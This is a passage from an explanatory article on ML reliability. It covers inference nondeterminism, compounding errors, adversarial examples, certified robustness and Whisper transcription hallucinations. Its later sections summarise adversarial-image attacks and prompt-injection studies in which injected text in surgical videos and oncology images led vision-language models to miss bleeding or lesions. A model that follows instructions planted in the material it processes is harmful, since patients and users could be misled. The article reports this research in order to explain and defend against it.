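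4. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the other one may now come first. Everything the model writes afterwards follows from that token.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then some continued with "Queens, New York" and others with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are correct, and the 80 texts don't necessarily give 80 different answers to a factual question.

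Horace He's team got all 1,000 texts to come out identical by rewriting three kinds of operation so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's parallel calculations finish, but the team found that this was not the main cause, because most of the operations give exactly the same result when repeated on the same batch.

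Rounding also matters at higher temperatures, where it slightly changes the odds of each draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was significant for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The softmax explains why. In a choice between two tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p) · d

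If d is 0.02, a probability of 50% moves by half a percentage point and one of 99% by only 0.02 points.

Reusing stored results can also cause rounding differences. Servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a conversation so that they don't have to compute them again at every turn. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. The researchers sent one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. When the server did not reuse stored results, repeated runs matched in every token. When it did, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proceeded differently in 37.4% of the tasks. The share rose to 82.5% for a compressed version that stores the model's weights in four bits instead of 16.

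The same study suggests that such differences don't necessarily make a model worse. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A developer who compares two models on one run each could mistake this variation for an improvement.

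Exact repeatability is possible, but it slows the model down. One task took 42 seconds with He's method instead of 26, according to a user's summary on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has a deterministic mode based on the same work, announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) found the slowdown substantial and suggested that this may be why people use such modes mainly for debugging and verification.

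### Changes of wording and changes of model

Two versions of a question are different inputs to a language model even if they mean the same to a person, and each token can affect the probabilities of the answer. Early chatbots were extremely sensitive to such differences. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of questions, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. That is the most extreme case they found, and the model is now very old, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the problem today.

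The same question can get different answers because the model has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that cloud providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. A customer cannot prevent this by fixing the seed or the temperature.

A newer version of a language model is not always better at a particular job. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. GPT-5 answered 142 correctly and the later GPT-5.2 answered 134. The gap could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2 got at least eight questions wrong that GPT-5 had got right. When given the same report of relevant evidence from a radiology reference source, each model answered 147 correctly.

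### When a classifier changes its answer

A deployed classifier has no prompt and does not sample its output, so it normally gives the same file the same score. Because of rounding, a different batch size may change the last digits of the score, but this changes the decision only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. The classifier also does not feed its output back in as input, so a tiny difference cannot grow into a different report.

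Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving a photograph by a single pixel could change the label a network gives it. Convolutional networks repeatedly discard some positions in an image to save computation, so a small shift changes which information they keep. Cropping or resizing a scan could accidentally have a similar effect, and someone who deliberately chooses the change can do much more damage.

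Training the same classifier again can also change its answers. A random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images, so a different seed produces a different network. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The copies were nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but differed more on some kinds of damaged photographs. The team found the same pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Those networks differed most on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

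D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate networks the developer ends up with. For example, one network may rely on a shortcut more than another does.

The problem seems smaller under familiar conditions. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, found that much of the difference in accuracy between seeds comes from the particular images in the test set. On fresh images of the same kind, the networks would be almost equally accurate. This does not weaken D'Amour's warning about changed conditions. Equally accurate classifiers can also give different answers, and two that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of patients if they make their mistakes on different ones. A hospital therefore has reason to test a retrained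 version even if the developer reports the same accuracy.

### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Multiple-choice questions suit this measure because, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, each answer is a single letter, so it is clear whether two answers match. With free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

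*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested leading chatbots by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. The team marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave "materially the same answer" over time and to differently worded questions. Many answers were reliable, but the team found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

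Full Fact tested chatbots much as the public uses them, so its findings are relevant but hard to explain. Over the ten weeks of testing, sampling, rounding and model updates could all have changed the answers. Some answers should also change when the facts change, and the team found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

A model that answers consistently can still be wrong, and so can several models that agree. In the radiology study, the evidence report raised the median share of models that chose the most popular answer from 85% (about 29 of the 34 models) to 97% (about 33). Agreement usually increased on the correct answer, but on 11 of the 169 questions it increased on a wrong one. A doctor who treated agreement between models as confirmation would have been misled on those questions.

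A stricter measure counts only the questions that a model answers correctly every time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all succeed is

pⁿ

A model that is right 99% of the time on each attempt has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 attempts all right. It can therefore be unsuitable for a job that allows no failures, unless something catches its mistakes.

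### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

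The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but require the same reasoning. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models tested got between 96% and 98% of single answers right, and all five scored 100% when one right answer in several attempts was enough. When every answer had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% of groups, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

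These scores also show that the errors are not independent. Astra got 97.8% of individual answers right. If the 16 answers in each group were independent, Astra would get all 16 right in about 70% of groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few groups.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that people would find shocking. Human raters made mistakes on these questions too, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt according to Faisal, which is lower than the best models scored.

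Most of the remaining errors are errors of perception, with about 73% of wrong answers coming from misreading an image. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason more helped much less with images than with text, probably because reasoning cannot recover a detail the model misperceived.

### Do errors compound over long outputs?

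Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that language models have a fundamental flaw. Each token that a model writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If that probability is constant and an error is permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently had a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

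The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. The risk of error varies greatly from token to token. In a sentence about somebody's birthday, the date is the risky part, and the words around it are nearly certain. Errors can also cluster, as Astra's did, which leaves more outputs error-free for the same average error rate.

Errors need not be permanent either, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it catches a share c of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

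(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

In a 100-step task with a 1% error rate per step, catching and correcting 90% of errors raises the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error from 37% to about 90%. That chance still falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a long enough task will almost certainly fail, but better correction can greatly increase the number of steps before that happens.

Experiments on long tasks support parts of both positions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simple task of many steps, giving them the plan and all the information they needed. The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and they made more mistakes when the earlier text contained mistakes of their own. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for those models. Larger models were still affected by their earlier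 errors, but letting models reason before answering greatly reduced the effect. The repeated false references in HalluHard show that stronger models can also carry their errors forward.

Correction can nevertheless work over very long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. They used 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model, so that earlier mistakes could not influence it, and sampled answers until one had a clear lead in votes. The system made every move correctly. Without correction, a system that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of doing this.

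The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers could divide it into tiny steps and tell the model what strategy to follow. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it fails when the model makes the same mistake on most attempts.

Mathematics is stronger evidence against LeCun's conclusion, because a single wrong step can make a proof fail and no one can supply the strategy for an open problem in advance. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This progress was formally verified, which means that a program checked every step of the argument. When such a program detects a wrong step, the model can try again, as often as necessary.

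Neither a chatbot describing an obscure research paper nor a model writing a radiology report has an equivalent checker. Either can search for a source or reread its own text, but if the radiology model misread the image, rereading the report will not reveal the mistake.

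## Inputs altered to cause errors

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone can also cause errors on purpose by slightly altering an image, a recording or a text before the model receives it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Fog or a new scanner changes images in ways unrelated to the model, but an attacker chooses the change most likely to cause an error, so it can be too small for a person to see.

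### Many small changes, one large effect

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "horse". The weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are negative. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by 0.01. No value moves by more than three of its 255 brightness levels, but all the changes push the score the same way:

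150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

Increasing the score from −7.5 to 7.5 raises a sigmoid's output from 0.06% to 99.94%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.04, because most of the changes would cancel out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and derived a quick attack on neural networks from it, the fast gradient sign method:

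x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise a penalty J, which depends on the image x and its correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the penalty. The method changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the penalty. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 made an ImageNet classifier label a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 left the digits readable but made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so low confidence is not a reliable warning of error.

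The linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are not linear between an image and its altered version, and that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above shows that a linear classifier can be vulnerable, but not that linearity makes deep networks vulnerable.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, Mozilla's transcription system, transcribed them as whatever phrase they chose, although each new waveform was more than 99.9% similar to the original. They needed full access to the network, and the attack failed when the recordings were played aloud.

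### Robust accuracy and defences that failed

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change up to a stated size. The figure can't be interpreted without that size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking that limits how far each pixel value may change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ranked classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier on each test.

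| Test | Largest change per value | Robust accuracy | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 levels of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robust classifiers are therefore less accurate on unaltered images. The gap in the last column overstates the effect of robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers also have different designs. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average gap of 8.5 points. The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so newer methods may do better.

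Most of these classifiers are robust because of adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial examples and trains the network to label them correctly. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the test used the same quick attack as the training, and a stronger one may still succeed.

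Many early defences failed because they disrupted the attack without correcting the classifier. Rounding the pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the fast gradient sign method cannot use it to find images that cause errors. Those images still exist, and an attacker can find them by other means, such as using a second network, since different networks often misclassify the same altered images. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore only an upper limit on the true value.

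RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients. According to Croce and colleagues, a large study with AutoAttack almost always found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. Because developers could tune a defence to this one test, the RobustBench website also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

Medical classifiers have the same weakness. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that invisible changes of about five brightness levels caused misdiagnoses on chest radiographs. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training only partly solves the problem. An attacker would need access to the image, perhaps through a hospital's scanner, storage or network. Someone with that access could also swap two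 patients' films, though a doctor might notice the swap more easily.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for damaging changes with a proof that none exists within a given distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
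2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if none is clearly ahead.

The label cannot change within the distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of any other, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies that get each label can change only a little.

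For a given image, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier, the one that takes the vote, gives the same label to every version within distance R. No attack of that size, known or unknown, can then change the label. The probabilities are estimated from random samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% in the main experiments.

The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct, and it does not apply to the original classifier used without noise. An attacker may still be able to make the vote so close that the software abstains. Turning a picture slightly usually changes the pixel values by much more than R, so rotations need their own certificates.

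Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each, or all 150,528 by about two thirds of a level, gives a distance of about 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated distance. On ImageNet it was 49% at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The attack in the linear example has a distance of 3.9, so people can overlook changes much larger than these certificates cover. Computing each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds.

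Later work has made certificates more practical. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, so current systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that this step distorts the image, and they raised certified accuracy by training the classifier on the worst distortions.

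Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a network whose score cannot change by more than K times the distance the image moves, so they don't need random sampling. With two labels, an image with score f(x) is guaranteed to keep its label within a distance of |f(x)|/K. In the linear example, K is about 3.9 if all the weights are the same size, so an image with a score of 7.5 keeps its label up to a distance of 1.9. In a deep network, the limits for the separate layers multiply, and the result is often too large to be useful. LipNeXt keeps K at 1 and scales to between one and two billion parameters.

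### Why text is harder to protect

Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. The number of changed words or letters is a poor guide to whether the right answer should stay the same, because adding "no" before "pneumothorax" reverses the meaning of a report, while a complete rewording may preserve it. The output is also harder to judge, because a robustness test has to compare whole distributions of responses, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out.

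The input can also contain instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the material to be processed as one sequence of tokens. If someone else wrote part of that material, such as a web page or a referral letter, the model may follow instructions in it as though they came from the user, which is called prompt injection. hChestXR, the radiograph classifier with seven findings, takes no instructions, so an attacker can make it report the wrong findings but cannot give it a different task.

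Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress. They write that even the simpler problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that researchers cannot agree on which inputs to allow or what counts as a failure for language models. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say that security against the worst case has barely improved. This difference matters more for attacks than for accidental errors, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

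### Two weaknesses in one model

Vision-language models can be misled by altered pixels, as image classifiers can, and by text, as language models can. Invisible changes to the pixels can alter the features that the image encoder passes to the language model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested such changes on 100 chest radiographs and found that they led vision-language models to give confident misdiagnoses. These models can also read writing in a picture, so an image can carry a false statement or an instruction.

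In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) measured this second weakness on 100 surgical video clips. They asked four models to do eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, polyps or forgotten gauze, and added misleading content to either the written prompt or the video.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading content throughout the video |
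|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Text that falsely reported no bleeding made the models miss real bleeding, and the opposite text made them report bleeding where there was none. The false text also made the models less accurate when they were asked to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding, so it affected more than the final answer. Describing the blood first made GPT-o4-mini-high more vulnerable to the attacks and Qwen less so, but the comparison used only ten clips.

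A surgeon might also trust a false message on a monitor, so some of these errors may come from misplaced trust in the display as much as from a failure to see. All four models are old by late 2026 standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted better than its predecessor and sometimes warned that the writing did not match the video. The figures therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how serious it is in current systems.

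An earlier study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), used images of 18 patients with cancer. Injected instructions raised the share of lesions missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team then tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither measure protected three of the four models, but the ethical instructions cut the success rate of attacks on the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 65% to 28%.

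### Certificates for free text

Randomised smoothing needs a fixed list of labels to count votes. If each different wording of a vision-language model's answer were a separate label, hardly any answer would get a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by using a second language model to group the answers, either by meaning or into categories such as harmful and harmless. They add noise to the image, leave the question unchanged, and certify the largest group.

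The second model makes mistakes, so the observed share q of answers in the largest group needs correcting. With two groups and an error rate e, the true share is

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If q is 90% and e is 5%, p is about 94%, so using the uncorrected 90% is cautious. The researchers prove that this holds whenever q is above 50% and e is below 50%. But the proof assumes that the second model errs equally often in both directions. If it only mistook harmful answers for harmless ones, the uncorrected share of harmless answers would be too high and the certificate could be false.

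In tests on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, processing 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors and gave about half the certified distance of 10,000 copies. The certificate covers only the group a response falls into. It could guarantee that a model keeps refusing a harmful request under any change to the image within distance R, but not that it uses the same words or that its statements are true. The same method could in principle certify that a radiology report keeps mentioning a pneumothorax, which would make the report a classifier for that one finding.

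No comparable certificate covers deliberate changes to text in general. Seferis and colleagues describe finding noise that does for prompts what bell-curve noise does for images as an open problem. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates against random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. However, attackers do not choose their changes at random, and the paper leaves long answers to future work.

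*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text against changes to the training data rather than to the input. Several models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on every token. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, altering k training examples cannot change it, because each altered example can move at most one vote from the winner to a rival. The strictest version of the guarantee requires every token to stay the same, which is much more than a reader needs, since many different sentences would describe the same radiograph correctly.

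## Speech recognition with three kinds of decoder

Comparisons between classifiers and language models are often unfair because the two do different jobs. Speech recognition allows a fairer comparison. Some recognisers are classifiers, some contain a small language model and some a large one, but all of them can be given the same recording to transcribe. They still differ in training data, which makes several of the results below harder to interpret.

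### From sound to words

All three designs start with an encoder, a network that turns the recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each covering a few hundredths of a second. The designs differ in the decoder, which turns the vectors into text.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) treats each short stretch of sound, or frame, as a small classification task:

1. For every frame, the network computes a softmax over the letters of the alphabet and one extra label, the blank, which means "no new letter here".
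2. The software takes the most likely label for each frame.
3. It merges neighbouring frames that have the same label.
4. It deletes the blanks.

If an underscore stands for the blank, the seven frames "i i _ l _ l l" become "i _ l _ l" and then "ill". Without the blank between the two ls, the result would be "il". Many different series of labels reduce to the same word, so the probability of a text is a sum over all of them:

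p(text | x) = Σ_paths Πₜ p(labelₜ | x)

Because of this sum, nobody has to mark where each letter begins in the training recordings. Each factor depends on the recording x but not on the letters chosen for other frames. The decoder can be as simple as a single layer on top of the encoder, as in the CTC models that *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes. The blank also gives the network a label for "none of these", which an ordinary image classifier lacks.

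Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the best-known encoder-decoder model. It handles 30 seconds of sound at a time and pads shorter recordings with silence, as Polok, Klement and colleagues explain in *DiCoW* (2025). The encoder turns each 30 seconds into 1,500 vectors. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, as a vision-language model writes a radiology report from an image. It also receives control tokens that specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate. The words already written help the decoder choose between words that sound alike, but they also allow it to continue a sentence when there is nothing to hear. Unlike with CTC, the length of the recording does not limit the length of the text.

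The newest design uses a full language model as the decoder. This model also writes token by token, but it has already learned from large amounts of text and could work without audio. As in a vision-language model, a connecting network links the encoder to the language model. Some of these networks pass on most of the encoder's vectors, while others compress them into far fewer.

### Word error rate

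The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the transcript with a correct reference text and counts three kinds of error:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a doctor dictates 100 words. One recogniser makes ten small slips, such as "a" for "the", which gives it a word error rate of 10%. Another gets every word right but adds "The patient also reports chest pain and takes warfarin daily." Those ten inserted words also give it an error rate of 10%, but they could harm the patient, whereas the small slips make the transcript slightly untidy.

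The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If a recording has no speech, the reference has no words and the formula would divide by zero, so researchers report the share of such recordings for which the model produces any text.

### Accuracy on ordinary speech

The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks recognisers by average WER. On 27 March 2026 it listed 86 systems. The table gives some of its results for short English recordings from meetings, audiobooks, talks and other sources.

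| System | Decoder | WER | Hours of audio transcribed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Encoder-decoder | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 7.44% | 146 |

Parakeet, the best CTC model, ranked 34th and made about two more errors per hundred words than the leader. Whisper-large-v3 generates text token by token, as the leading models do, but did no better than Parakeet. Training data and encoders must therefore account for part of the gap.

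Meta's Omnilingual models allow a closer comparison because they include a CTC version and a token-by-token version built on the same kind of encoder. On recordings in five European languages, Srivastav and colleagues measured a WER of 5.84% for the large CTC version and 4.39% for the token-by-token version. The token-by-token version made about a quarter fewer errors but took about seven times as long.

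The advantage can disappear in languages that recognisers handle less well. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared smaller versions of the same two models by character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters. The CTC version scored 28.5% and the token-by-token version 27.8%. When the researchers further trained a wider range of recognisers, the CTC models had the lowest median error rate, at 12.0%, compared with 14.8% for encoder-decoder models and 17.8% for recognisers with a language model. The CTC models had a head start, since their developers list between 143 and more than 1,600 languages, compared with at most 99 for the others. Their lead was smaller on 12 languages that no developer lists.

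A recogniser can also use a language model without generating text token by token. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) describes systems that pass the audio through Qwen3, a large language model, and then decode the words with CTC. These systems made fewer errors than a large CTC model without Qwen3. Some of the accuracy of the newest recognisers may therefore come from what the language model learned from text, rather than from predicting each word from the words before it.

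### Recordings without speech

Whisper often produces text when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested two recognisers on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noises such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips (all but three), and Conformer-CTC-Large, a popular CTC model, did so for 13.52%.

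The team counted any text as a hallucination. For 55.2% of the clips, Whisper output only the word "so". It output more than five tokens for 8.5% of the clips, which is a better estimate of how often it produced text that could mislead a reader. The two models also had different training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

Whisper has a safeguard against such output. Its decoder estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the software can discard the text if the estimate is high. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded the text when this probability was above 60%. Whisper-large-v3 still produced text for 76% of the UrbanSound8K clips. Whisper-small did so for only 12%, slightly less than the CTC model in the other test, so encoder-decoder models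 do not always produce text when there is no speech.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the exact rule for discarding text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) discarded a text only if Whisper also assigned low confidence to its words. Under that rule, Whisper-small hallucinated on 67% of the same clips. Whisper often assigns high confidence to invented words, so the extra condition keeps many of them from being discarded.

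The largest test, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), used 301,317 recordings of noise, animals, machines and silence. Whisper-large-v3 produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. When the team cut or extended 200 sounds to a set length, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten and 62% at thirty, so the short clips of UrbanSound8K are a hard case for Whisper.

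Whisper's decoder makes fluent inventions possible, but the training data explain why it produces these particular ones. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and some were credits for subtitle writers. Whisper learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of internet audio, and nobody checked the accompanying text by hand. If a video ends in music while the subtitles thank the viewer, training rewards the model for writing thanks when it receives music.

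Recognisers with a full language model can also produce words from silence. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not the Whisper model, tested four of them on recordings that should have produced no text. They produced text for 25% to 36% of the recordings. A fifth system, which the researchers had trained to account for uncertainty in the sound, did so for 4.5%. The recordings differ from those in the Whisper tests, so the rates do not show which design is worse.

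### Invented passages in real conversations

Invented text also appears in transcripts of real speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, often after accurately transcribing what the person did say.

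The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a confused passage in which he "killed a number of people". Other inventions included false names, illnesses and website addresses. Inventions were more common in recordings with more time without speech, which is typical of aphasia, so the error most affected people who may find it hardest to correct a transcript.

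Koenecke and colleagues looked for inventions by transcribing each recording twice and checking for text that changed, because invented sentences often differ between runs. They could have missed any that stayed the same, so 1.4% may be too low. Even so, inventions have little effect on WER. The recordings averaged about 14 words, so if every invention had been ten words long, together they would have raised the WER by only about one percentage point.

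In October 2024, Fortune (2024) published an Associated Press investigation in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described the same problem. The problem still matters, even though the 2023 version of Whisper is now old. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still widely used, and developers train newer recognisers on its transcripts, which can pass on its errors.

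### Accents and missing sound

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of the three designs in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They used about 43,000 English recordings to test one CTC model, three sizes of Whisper and five recognisers with a language model. They then damaged the recordings in several ways, such as silencing 30% of the sound in scattered pieces. The table shows results for Fair-Speech, a collection in which people in the United States all read the same sentences.

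| Model | Decoder | WER, intact | WER, 30% silenced | Repetitions as a share of insertions, 30% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | CTC | 32.2% | 58.9% | under 2% |
| Whisper-small | Encoder-decoder | 11.5% | 57.8% | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 7.8% | 36.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Language model, low compression | 4.7% | 33.9% | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Language model, medium compression | 6.6% | 35.8% | 30% |
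| Granite-Speech-8B | Language model, high compression | 8.0% | 38.4% | about half |

The CTC model, Wav2Vec2, did worst throughout, but the comparison is unfair because it learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks, while Whisper had 680,000 hours of varied recordings. On audiobooks, Wav2Vec2's WER was 1.8%, slightly better than Whisper-large-v3's. Its WER of 32.2% on Fair-Speech, which people recorded on mobile devices, is better evidence of distribution shift than of a weakness in CTC.

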